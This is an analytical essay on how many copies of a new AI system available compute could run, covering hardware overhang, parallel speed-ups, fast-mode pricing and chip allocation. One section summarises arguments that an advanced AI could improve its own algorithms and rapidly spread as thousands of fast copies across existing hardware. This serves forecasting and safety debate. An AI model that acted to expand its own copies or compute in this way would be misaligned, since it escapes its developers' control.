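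Another way to estimate the number of copies is to start from the number of chips. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* multiplies 24,000 H100s, the size of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 70B, by 2,000 tokens per second per chip. At 40 tokens per second per copy, this gives 1.2 million copies. But a cluster that size could train a 70-billion-weight model in little more than a week. Such an implausibly short training time is a sign that the model and the cluster are mismatched, which is easy to overlook. Meta was also training a model with about 400 billion weights. For that model, throughput per chip would be about a sixth as high, so the cluster would run about 210,000 copies at 40 tokens per second, or a million at human pace. The million at human pace is close to the 0.8 million from the first method.

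### Reinforcement learning, sparse models and long texts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating an attempt takes two operations per weight for each token, and training on it takes another six. If the attempts contain R tokens in total and the developer trains on all of them, the compute for the whole of training could generate 3·D + 4·R tokens. This doesn't mean that more copies can run at once, because the same chips spent longer on the work. It would also be a mistake to divide the example's 60 trillion tokens by the total training time. If reinforcement learning took another 100 days, that would halve the estimate, even though the chips could still run the same number of copies.

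Reinforcement learning has a larger effect on what each copy achieves, because it teaches models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A person gets through about 30,000 in that time. On such tasks, 200,000 copies running at human pace do the work of 6,000 to 60,000 people working continuously. Eth and Davidson allow for a much worse case, in which the first systems able to automate AI research think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts.

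Epoch AI's own count is uncertain mainly for the same reason. It estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, which would equal the thinking of 80 million people working eight-hour days if one AI token were worth one human token. Its second method, based on the software tasks, gave 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It noted that these workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

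For a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, N is the number of active weights in both training and generation, so the factor of three still holds. An estimate that starts from the number of chips must also use the active weights. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, using all 1.6 trillion weights instead of the 49 billion active ones would make the estimated number of copies 33 times too small. However, a sparse model needs large batches to keep its chips busy, which tends to lower utilization in generation. Sparse models also need less compute to train on each token, so a developer can train on more tokens with the same compute, which raises D and therefore the number of copies.

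Long texts can change the result more than either of these adjustments, because the count of two operations per weight leaves out the work of consulting earlier text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how fast all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. It corrected for real performance using 111 benchmark runs, in which the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The last column converts the results into the number of copies that could run at human pace.

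| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Copies at human pace |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 700 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 60 million |

The same chips can run only one-fortieth as many copies with the longest inputs as with the shortest. This calculation assumes that the chips process every input token, but an agent that keeps its key-value cache between steps avoids repeating most of that work, so the true figure for agents is probably higher than 60 million. Any estimate of copies depends at least as much on the assumed text length and the treatment of the cache as on the number of chips.

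### How much hardware exists

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak arithmetic counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The total tripled during 2025. AI 2027 had forecast that it would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027. For 2025, its starting point was too high and its growth rate too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

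Growth has since slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with Epoch AI's figure of roughly sixfold for 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, equal to a tenth of the computing power all makers had sold by the end of 2025.

Total memory bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that bandwidth grew 4.1-fold a year and reached about 70 million terabytes per second at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats this total as a rough measure of the world's capacity to run models. It explains in its notes on the method that the figure counts chips shipped, including some not yet installed, and leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras. Adding those makers would distort the total.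 OpenAI's contract with Cerebras could cover about 17,000 wafers, which would have more than five times the bandwidth of all the counted chips together but would run only a few hundred sets of a trillion-weight model.

Capacity to run AI agents, measured by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 73% of it. But the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. For projections of several years, it therefore seems safer to use the 3.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI expects for a fixed model and text length than the 4.6-fold figure. At 3.4-fold a year, the world could run about 40 times as many copies of one model after three years.

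### The dispute over hardware overhang

A new system's hardware overhang is the existing computing power beyond what one copy needs. It comes from the chips used to train the system and any others that the owner can rent, buy or take from other uses. If the overhang is large, the system can begin work in very many copies, or at high speed, within days.

Some people who worried about the dangers of AI concluded that developers should build advanced systems as early as possible. They reasoned that while hardware is scarce, the smartest system would need nearly all of it, so nobody could suddenly run thousands of copies at great speed. Its abilities would then grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and society would have time to adapt. If developers waited while chips piled up, there would be enough chips to run a huge number of copies of the first advanced system.

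Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply first that intelligence may have thresholds. A system that at first needs much of the world's hardware might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards thousands of fast copies could run on the same hardware. Second, if it is training that needs so much hardware, that hardware can run copies once training ends. They also argue that making ever smarter systems sooner doesn't help anyone learn how to make them safe, because safety work has to proceed one step after another.

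The second reply is the hardest to answer because it follows from the arithmetic of training. Even GPT-3's training compute could have run thousands of copies for a year. The argument for building early keeps some force, because an earlier system arrives with fewer copies. The compute used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could generate 67 times as much text with that model as GPT-3's training compute could with GPT-3. Early development can therefore shrink the overhang, but can't remove it as long as training a model takes so much more compute than running it.

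Progress in AI seems to have driven much of the growth in AI hardware. Sales of AI computing power grew fastest in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Chip factories could also respond quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT they already made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. This is evidence against the overhang argument for building AI early, which also depends on chips piling up whether or not AI advances. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used that argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then set out to build far more computing hardware. That is a reason to doubt his motives, but it doesn't refute the argument.

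By 2026 few of these chips were idle. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply, and may already exceed supply for long texts. The demand estimates are very rough, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that produce the tokens are. If the estimates are even roughly right, most of the chips in a new system's overhang are already in use, and the system's owner has to stop other work to use them.

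### Which work divides

Extra copies save time when they can work on separate parts of a job without waiting for one another. Checking a thousand contracts for the same clause can be divided almost perfectly among copies. A second copy has little to do in a long proof, or in a search for a software fault where each test depends on the result of the last. Most projects contain both kinds of work. Someone has to plan the parts, several copies do them, and someone has to fit the results together.

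Splitting a job pays only if

planning + longest part + merging < sum of all the parts

Suppose a job has four parts that need 10,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens. One copy has to write all 18,000 tokens. Four copies working at once finish in the time it takes to write the longest part, 10,000 tokens, so splitting the job saves time only if planning and merging take fewer than 8,000. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes a program that applies a test of this kind before it splits work among agents. The program estimates output tokens rather than minutes, because minutes vary with server load and a task that is hard for a person isn't always slow for a model.

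*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) gives measured times for a program that scores research papers. The program spends about 28 seconds working out what the user wants and writing search queries, then an average of 25.4 seconds scoring each paper. With five papers scored in sequence, it takes 154.8 seconds in total. Running five copies of the scorer in parallel would cut this to an estimated 53.3 seconds, making the program 2.9 times as fast.

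That estimate is probably too favourable. It uses the average time for one paper, but the user has to wait for the slowest of the five. One call in twenty took 49 seconds or more. If the slowest takes 40 seconds, the total is 68 seconds and the speed-up drops to 2.3. The error grows with the number of copies, because a very slow call becomes more likely.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how much time a team saves. They gave teams of one to five agents coding jobs with 20 parts each, such as building a library of mathematical functions, and assigned the parts in advance. In the most divisible version, 18 parts were independent. In the mixed version, ten parts formed a chain, and in the most sequential version, 16 parts depended on one another. Each team used a single model (Claude Sonnet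 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) and repeated each job five times.

Amdahl's law sets a limit for each version, with the number of agents replacing the gain in generation speed. Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work divides, 1.7 times if half does, and 1.2 times if a fifth does. The teams stayed within these limits, and on the most sequential jobs they gained almost nothing. On the most divisible jobs the average speed-up was 2.2 times, well below the limit. Most of the shortfall came from Gemini and GPT-5.2 teams, while teams of Claude agents about matched the limit. The loss from coordination therefore depends on the model as well as the job.

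Assigning the parts in advance removed much of the difficulty of teamwork. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents choose their own parts in a second experiment, the teams had conflicts over shared files and spent extra effort on messages. The researchers expected a central planner to reduce these conflicts but to leave the team waiting whenever one agent was slow. Few real projects come with 20 parts already defined and tested, so the first experiment probably shows close to the best case.

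Extra copies can also all attempt the same task, which improves the result rather than saving time. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports tests on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The table shows how often at least one attempt was right, how often a majority vote was right, and how often another agent found the right answer after examining all the attempts.

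| Attempts | At least one right | Majority vote | Merging agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | – |
| 2 | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 57% | 67% |
| 8 | 73% | 61% | 71% |

Each doubling of the number of copies adds less than the one before. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance on every question, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time. The actual figure was 73%, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. With eight attempts, a better way of merging answers could add at most two percentage points, so further gains would require a better model or more varied attempts.

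Eight attempts also cost about eight times as much as one, plus the cost of merging. In one set of runs, tool calls cost 4.5 times as much as the model's own text, so cheaper tokens alone would save little. Running the eight attempts in parallel takes about as long as the slowest one, plus the merging agent's time.

### The parallel penalty

Models of research progress usually represent these losses with a single exponent:

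pace of research = speed of each copy × (number of copies)^λ

Here λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. The amount by which it falls below 1 is the parallel penalty. The penalty arises because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, running 100 times as many copies makes research 10 times as fast, while running each copy 100 times as fast makes research 100 times as fast, provided that experiments keep up.

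Nobody has measured λ for large numbers of AI copies, and there are arguments that it could be higher or lower than for people. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that identical copies should cooperate better than people, because they understand each other's text and can all receive the same update to their weights. Eth and Davidson add that a system can work out a research plan and then copy itself, so that every copy starts with the plan. Commenters on the first post replied that identical copies share the same blind spots and that human groups gain from their diversity. The BrowseComp results support the commenters' view but don't test the benefit of shared updates, which might matter more in projects that last for months.

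A single exponent is also a crude summary. For five agents, the Amdahl limits in the coding experiment correspond to a λ of about 0.8 on the most divisible jobs, 0.3 on the mixed ones and 0.1 on the most sequential. The two formulas also give very different results for large numbers of copies. With λ = 0.5, 200,000 copies make research about 450 times as fast, and adding more would always help. Under Amdahl's law, a project that is 90% divisible can become at most ten times as fast, however many copies work on it. The power law suits a whole field with many open questions, where new copies can start new projects, while Amdahl's law suits a single project with a fixed goal.

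The value of λ determines how fast an owner should run each copy when the number of chips is fixed. In theory, an owner can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast, which speeds up research whenever λ is below two thirds. On real chips, the same speed-up requires giving up more copies when speeds are already high. The table applies the formula to SemiAnalysis's May 2026 results for DeepSeek R1 on the GB200 rack, with the pace of research at 25 tokens per second set to 1.

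| Tokens per second per copy | Copies on the same chips | Pace if λ = 0.3 | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75 | 221 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 125 | 58 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 250 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Running fewer, faster copies helps research up to a point, but the top speed isn't the best choice for any of these values of λ. Research is up to about twice as fast at 75 to 125 tokens per second as at 25. The table assumes that work speeds up in proportion to token generation. If agents spend much of their time waiting for tools or experiments, the best speed is lower.

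### One fast copy or many slow ones

On the same GB200 rack, the hardware that runs one copy at 250 tokens per second could instead run about 760 copies at 25 tokens per second each. The next table compares these two options on three jobs, leaving out tool use. The first job is to write 760 separate reports of 3,000 tokens each. The second is a single chain of reasoning 90,000 tokens long. The third is to write a program that needs 10,000 tokens of planning and merging, done in sequence, and 30 independent parts of 3,000 tokens each.

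| Job | One copy at 250 tokens per second | Up to 760 copies at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | 2.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| One chain of reasoning | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Program with 30 parts | 6.7 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Using both kinds of copy works better for the program. A fast copy takes 40 seconds in total to plan the work and merge the parts, and 30 slow copies take two minutes to write the parts. The whole job takes 2.7 minutes and needs only about 4% more hardware than the fast copy alone, because each slow copy uses so little hardware.

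Eight slow copies can make eight attempts at a hard question in parallel. A single copy that is ten times as fast can make eight attempts one after another in less time than a slow copy needs for one, and it can use what it learned from each failure in the next attempt. However, the eight slow copies together use only about a hundredth of the hardware that the fast one needs.

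## How much of its compute a developer gives a new system, and why

When a new system arrives, most of the chips that could run it are already training other models, running experiments or answering customers. A forecaster has to estimate how many of them the developer will move to the new system. Developers' prices and product lists show that they don't move every chip, although the argument for doing so is sound up to a point, since leaving a better system short of chips seems to waste money.

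### The argument from the cost of idle chips

A developer pays for a chip whether or not it does anything useful. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour. With its share of the server and the cooling, it draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Switching the chip off therefore saves about 6% of its cost. The developer gains far more by using each chip-hour for the most valuable work available, and a better system makes more valuable work possible.

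Suppose the older models earn $3 per chip-hour and the new one would earn $5. A developer with 100,000 chips then gives up $200,000 in income for every hour it delays the switch, or about $1.75 billion a year. Competitors that switch can use the extra income to outbid it for more chips. A system that can do the work of AI researchers might also be worth more inside the company than any customer would pay for it.

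To conclude that the new system will get every chip, one has to assume that:

1. a chip costs nearly as much idle as busy;
2. the developer can move chips between uses quickly and cheaply;
3. an hour of the new system is worth more than an hour of any other use of the same chip;
4. this is as true of the last chip as of the first;
5. no contract, law or safety concern prevents the move.

The assumption about the last chip is the most doubtful. Suppose the older models earn $4 per chip-hour. The new system would earn $10 an hour on each of the first 30,000 chips, $5 on each of the next 30,000 and $3 on each of the last 40,000, because the customers who will pay the most are served first. The developer does best by moving 60,000 chips to the new system and leaving 40,000 on the older models. The newest system then runs on only 60% of the chips, even though all of them are busy.

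### Where the argument comes from

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined an older claim that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI before 2060. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), which summarizes their talk, distinguished two cases. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies, and progress will then follow the growth of hardware. If software is the constraint, hardware will keep improving until somebody writes the program, and the owner can then immediately run many copies or very fast ones.

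Sandberg thought software was probably the harder part. Computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved comparably. He suspected that research depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year would be unlikely to achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

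Salamon (2011) similarly argued that an AI system could think faster as soon as faster machines existed, because people can copy software and move it to any available hardware. She and Luke Muehlhauser developed this point in the 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which describes AI systems spreading in many copies across existing hardware.

These arguments are mainly about what the hardware could run. Whether its owners would give it to a new system depends on how much each additional chip is worth to them. Sandberg assumed that a system's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware, whether the owner uses the hardware for speed, greater mental power or more copies. If he were right, the last chip would be worth as much as the first, and the owner would have no reason to stop adding chips. The experiments with teams of agents suggest that additional chips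 are worth less, since five agents usually did much less than five times the work of one.

### Revenue per chip-hour

For a service that sells tokens,

revenue per chip-hour = tokens per second per chip × 3,600 × price per token

A faster service produces fewer tokens per chip, so it earns more only if its price rises by a larger factor than its throughput falls. In SemiAnalysis's May 2026 results for DeepSeek R1 on the GB200 rack, each chip processed 14,125 input and output tokens per second when each user got 25 tokens per second. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, the chip would earn $5.08 an hour. Each chip processed only 4,130 tokens per second when each user got 125, so the price would have to be 34 cents per million to earn the same amount.

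The break-even price for a given speed-up depends heavily on the starting speed. The table covers services that each become 2.5 times as fast. It uses the same benchmark results, interpolated between the tested speeds, and sets revenue per chip-hour at the standard speed to 1.

| Standard speed (tokens per second) | Fast speed | Output per chip falls by a factor of | Revenue at twice the price | Revenue at six times the price |
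|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 125 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 150 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 200 | 21 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For this model and rack, doubling the price covers the cost of a 2.5-fold speed-up only if the standard service runs at about 40 tokens per second or less. If it already runs at 80, the operator would lose money on the same speed-up even at six times the price.

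### What developers charge for speed

Anthropic began selling a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. It wrote text 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. A launch discount halved the fast version's price for the first ten days, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026, in *Claude*). By June the premium had dropped sharply for Opus 4.8. An earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists its fast price as $50 per million output tokens, compared with $150 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The standard price for all three was $25.

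| Service | Speed relative to standard | Standard output price per million tokens | Fast output price | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 | $25 | $150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | up to 2.5 | $25 | $50 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 2.5 | $40 | $80 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | not stated | $50 | $100 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 6 | $50 | $300 | 6 |
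| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | not stated | $40 | $120 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | not stated | $40 | $240 | 6 |

The Fable prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the GPT prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

Anthropic cut its price multiple for fast mode from six to two, although the speed-up stayed the same. The speed comparisons that Er made for Cerebras imply that Opus 4.8 writes about 150 tokens per second in fast mode, and so about 60 in standard mode. If its cost curve looked like DeepSeek R1's, the higher speed would cut output per chip by a factor of 5.6, which a price multiple of six would cover but two would not. Better chips or software may have made high speeds cheaper by the time Opus 4.8 came out, or Anthropic may have accepted a lower profit on fast tokens. Opus 4.8, whose size is secret, could also have a flatter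 cost curve than R1.

The surcharge on input is another possible explanation. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, fast mode mainly speeds up writing and does little to shorten the wait before the first token, yet the higher price also applies to input. At standard rates, a request to Fable 5.2 with 8,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 6.4 cents for input and 4 cents for output. Fast mode doubles the total from 10.4 to 20.8 cents. If reading the input costs Anthropic the same in both modes, all of the extra 10.4 cents can go towards producing output at lower throughput. The output then brings in 14.4 cents, 3.6 times as much as before, although its listed price has only doubled. An estimate of the lost throughput based on the output price alone can therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

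OpenAI also charges less for slower service. Its batch service costs half the standard price. For some models, customers who can wait up to two hours for background work pay 30% less, and those who can wait eight hours pay 40% less. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore cost $20, $24, $28, $40, $80 or $120, depending on how soon the customer needs them. Such discounts make sense if chips would otherwise stand idle at quiet times, which supports the assumption that idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones. Delayed work also lets an operator fill larger batches, so one can't infer from the discounts how many chips are idle.

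### How much customers value speed

Erdil tried to infer the value of speed from the speeds that commercial services offered in 2024. He assumed that customers choose the service with the highest value of

(tokens per second)^α / price per million tokens

The exponent α measures how steeply value rises with speed. If α is 1, doubling the speed at which a token is delivered doubles its value, and if α is 3, it makes the token worth eight times as much. In this model, competing providers run at the point on the cost-speed frontier where another 1% of speed adds α% to the cost. Beyond that point, extra speed costs more than it is worth to the customer.

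Erdil needed an α of about 3 to match the services' speeds and prices. His paper uses this value in the text, but the caption of the table of resulting speeds gives 4. This makes little difference to the best speed, because the cost curve is so steep there. The next table shows the best speed for DeepSeek R1 on the GB200 rack under each exponent, again interpolated between the tested speeds.

| α | Value of a token at twice the speed | Best speed (tokens per second) | Equivalent λ for research |
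|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 58 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 times | 83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 times | 109 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8 times | 123 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 times | 137 | 0.20 |

The last column applies to a developer that uses the chips for its own research. The number of copies is the total output divided by the speed of each copy. Putting this into the earlier formula for the pace of research, where λ is the exponent on the number of copies, gives α = 1/λ − 1. An exponent of 3 on speed is therefore reasonable for a research team if running 16 times as many copies would only double its pace (λ = 1/4).

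An exponent α of 3 can't describe most customers in 2026. It would make a 2.5-fold speed-up worth almost 16 times the standard price. Anthropic charges only twice the standard price, so hardly anyone would still use standard mode. Yet Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends standard mode for long autonomous tasks and batch processing, and OpenAI gives discounts to customers who wait. At twice the standard price, a 2.5-fold speed-up is worth buying only for customers whose α is at least 0.76. At the original sixfold price, the threshold was 1.96.

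Erdil's estimate may be too high because he treats every choice of speed as a response to customers' preferences. As he points out, a provider may have too few requests to fill a large batch, which makes its service fast and expensive per token even if nobody cares much about speed. His formula also gives every customer the same exponent, although a programmer watching an agent work has much more use for speed than a company that needs a report by morning. Part of the difference may also come from errors in his calculated cost curve, since he chose α to make that curve fit the data.

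In Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026), Katelyn Lesse, who leads engineering for Anthropic's developer platform, says many users want the best intelligence per dollar and per second. Taken literally, that is Erdil's formula with an α of 1. Her colleague Angela Jiang adds that some work, such as operating a computer through its screen, needs much higher speeds than models offered at the time. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI also promises steadier speeds at peak times, so some buyers may be paying to avoid slow periods more than to raise their average speed.

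The price of an hour saved is easier to judge than an exponent:

price per hour saved = 3,600 × (fast price − standard price) / (1/standard speed − 1/fast speed)

If GPT-6 Astra writes 50 tokens per second in Standard and 300 in Ultrafast, each hour saved costs $54. For Opus 4.8, at 60 and 150 tokens per second, it costs $9, and would have cost $45 at the original sixfold premium. These figures leave out the surcharge on input, which can be the larger part of an agent's bill. They may still help explain why fast mode appeals to a well-paid engineer waiting for an answer. It is less useful for an agent working overnight, when nobody is waiting.

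### What developers use their chips for

Developers use their chips for research and development as well as for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend less than 30% of their research and development compute on final training runs, which produce the models they release. The rest goes to things like trying out designs, generating data and training models that never become products. This agrees with Epoch AI's earlier finding for OpenAI in 2024.

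We can't infer how many chips a run uses at once from its share of annual spending. A developer that devoted all its research chips to one final run for three months would use only 25% of its research compute for the year. When that run ended, all those chips could run the new model, at least until the next experiments began. So Epoch AI's finding is compatible with a developer having a very large supply of chips available on the day training ends. It mainly shows that developers have a lot of other research for those chips to do afterwards.

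The finding also casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which assumes that companies use a third as much compute for research as for training. If final runs take at most 30% of the total, everything else takes at least 2.3 times as much compute as those runs, which is at least seven times the ratio Whitfill and Wu assume. The gap would be smaller if the news report behind their ratio counted unsuccessful or preparatory runs as training.

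Developers also run new models for their own staff, sometimes before anyone else gets them. Anthropic's teams had been building with the faster Opus 4.6 before customers could buy it, according to the company's announcement, which Willison quotes. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* describes how the company's researchers use Ultrafast to query data and search internal sources. Neither company says how many chips it uses for this.

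Internal use could grow enormously if automated researchers come to outnumber human ones as greatly as Eth and Davidson expect. However, those researchers need chips for their experiments, and the economists' formula for research progress lets us estimate how a developer should divide its chips. If it cares only about the pace of progress,

chips for experiments / chips for thinking = s^(−ρ/(1−ρ))

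As before, ρ is how easily thinking can replace experiments. The quantity s is how much one chip adds to today's total thinking, divided by how much it adds to today's total experiments. With a ρ of 0, the best choice is to split the chips evenly between thinking and experiments, however good the AI researchers are. With a ρ of −0.4, experiments should get 66% of the chips if s is 10 and 79% if s is 100. With this ρ, better researchers make experiments scarcer and more valuable, so the developer should run fewer researchers per experiment. Only a positive ρ would justify giving most of the chips to thinking as researchers improve.

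This result depends on the formula giving equal weight to thinking and experiments, and nobody has measured the actual weights for automated research. But it shows why a developer wouldn't necessarily give a very capable system all of its chips, even if it ignored customers and had no other reason to hold back.

### How quickly customers move to new models

Developers can move some users to a new model within a day. Anthropic made Claude Opus 5 the default for Claude Max subscribers on the day it came out (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*). People who use a chat app mostly accept the default, so the developer can send their next question to the new model.

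Businesses that build software on a model switch to new models more slowly, because they have to retest their programs. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists 13 models for sale on 31 August 2026, including five versions of Opus, from 4.5 to 5, all at the same standard price. Customers who stayed with Opus 4.5 therefore saved nothing per token, and presumably stayed because the old version worked. OpenAI's price list still gives rates for customers' adapted versions of GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, though it marks that model as deprecated, meaning due for removal.

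A price list doesn't show how much people use each model. The oldest models may account for very few tokens, but even a model with few users needs at least one full set of weights loaded on chips, and its small batches waste capacity. Developers therefore have a reason to retire old models once traffic has fallen far enough.

Developers retire fast versions of their models sooner than standard ones. Anthropic deprecated fast mode for Opus 4.7 on 25 June 2026 and removed it on 24 July, but the model was still on the August price list. Opus 4.8 came out in May and had its fast mode for about six months, until 30 November. Developers thus seem to move the chips best suited to fast service to new models within months, while continuing ordinary service for older models.

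The newest model isn't always the most profitable use of a chip. In August, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $5. If a chip can produce more than ten times as many Haiku tokens as Fable tokens, it earns more per hour running Haiku. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday coding and office work. Ordinary users may see little difference in the answers, and if the cheaper model also needs fewer chips, the developer can serve more people.

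### Limits on moving chips

Developers seem to have less fast capacity than customers want. Anthropic put some customers on a waiting list for the fast version of Opus 4.8, according to its *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist*, and fast mode has its own limits on tokens per minute. OpenAI may process some requests at Standard speed and price when Fast mode is slow and a customer's traffic is growing too quickly. It selects some Ultrafast customers by how well their work suits the service, and it is selling Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 at half its later price until March. A company that cared only about immediate revenue would raise the price until no customers were waiting, so both decisions suggest that OpenAI also values finding out who needs speed and winning long-term customers.

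Chips are becoming less interchangeable too. Hamidou Dia of Google Cloud told Journal du Net that Google now has one TPU for training and another for running models. A chip designed for training can still generate text, but less efficiently, so when a training run ends, the freed chips add less useful capacity than you would expect from their number. The problem is worse for Cerebras wafers, which developers buy almost entirely for fast generation.

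Some customers have reserved capacity in advance through OpenAI's Scale Tier, which guarantees them a set amount of traffic, or Anthropic's similar Priority Tier. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, some of OpenAI's large customers can receive credits if responses are too slow, so taking chips away from an older model could cost OpenAI money. Location rules have a similar effect, because customers who need their data to stay in the EU can use GPT-6.1 Sol in Fast mode but not GPT-6 Astra. General spending commitments matter less, because OpenAI counts every processing mode towards them and a customer can move to a newer model without breaking the contract.

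Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a developer could come close to bankruptcy if its revenue grows even a year later than it planned for when buying compute. This risk gives developers a reason to order fewer chips, which leaves less spare capacity for the next system. It also gives them a strong reason to keep using the chips they have already bought to bring in revenue.

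Safety precautions can keep a new system off most of the chips that serve customers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations, then to ordinary subscribers within days. Precautions also mean that Anthropic has to keep some older models running as substitutes. When its safeguards flag a cybersecurity question to Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 usually answers it, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions.

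A failed safety test can stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's price list skips from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecast that assumed GPT-6.1 Astra would get all of OpenAI's chips from its planned October release would have been wrong about every chip meant for customers, even if its estimate of the model's speed was accurate.

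Lawmakers may add further delays. Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Another, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law. Release rules would mainly affect customers' use, and a developer might run the new model on more chips internally while waiting for approval. Limits on how fast capabilities grow could also restrict internal research.

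### Estimating the newest system's share

"All the chips are busy" and "all the chips run the newest system" are separate claims. The evidence from prices and waiting lists mostly supports the first. It can be true while experiments, training runs and a dozen older models take up most of the capacity. To estimate the newest system's share, a forecaster can divide the chips into those for research and those for customers:

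share = research share × part running the new system + customer share × part running the new system

The table assumes that 60% of the chips do research and 40% serve customers. All the percentages are illustrative, since developers don't publish them.

| Case | Part of research chips running the new system | Part of customer chips running it | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 5% | 20% | 11% |
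| Ordinary release | 15% | 50% | 29% |
| System that automates research | 50% | 80% | 62% |

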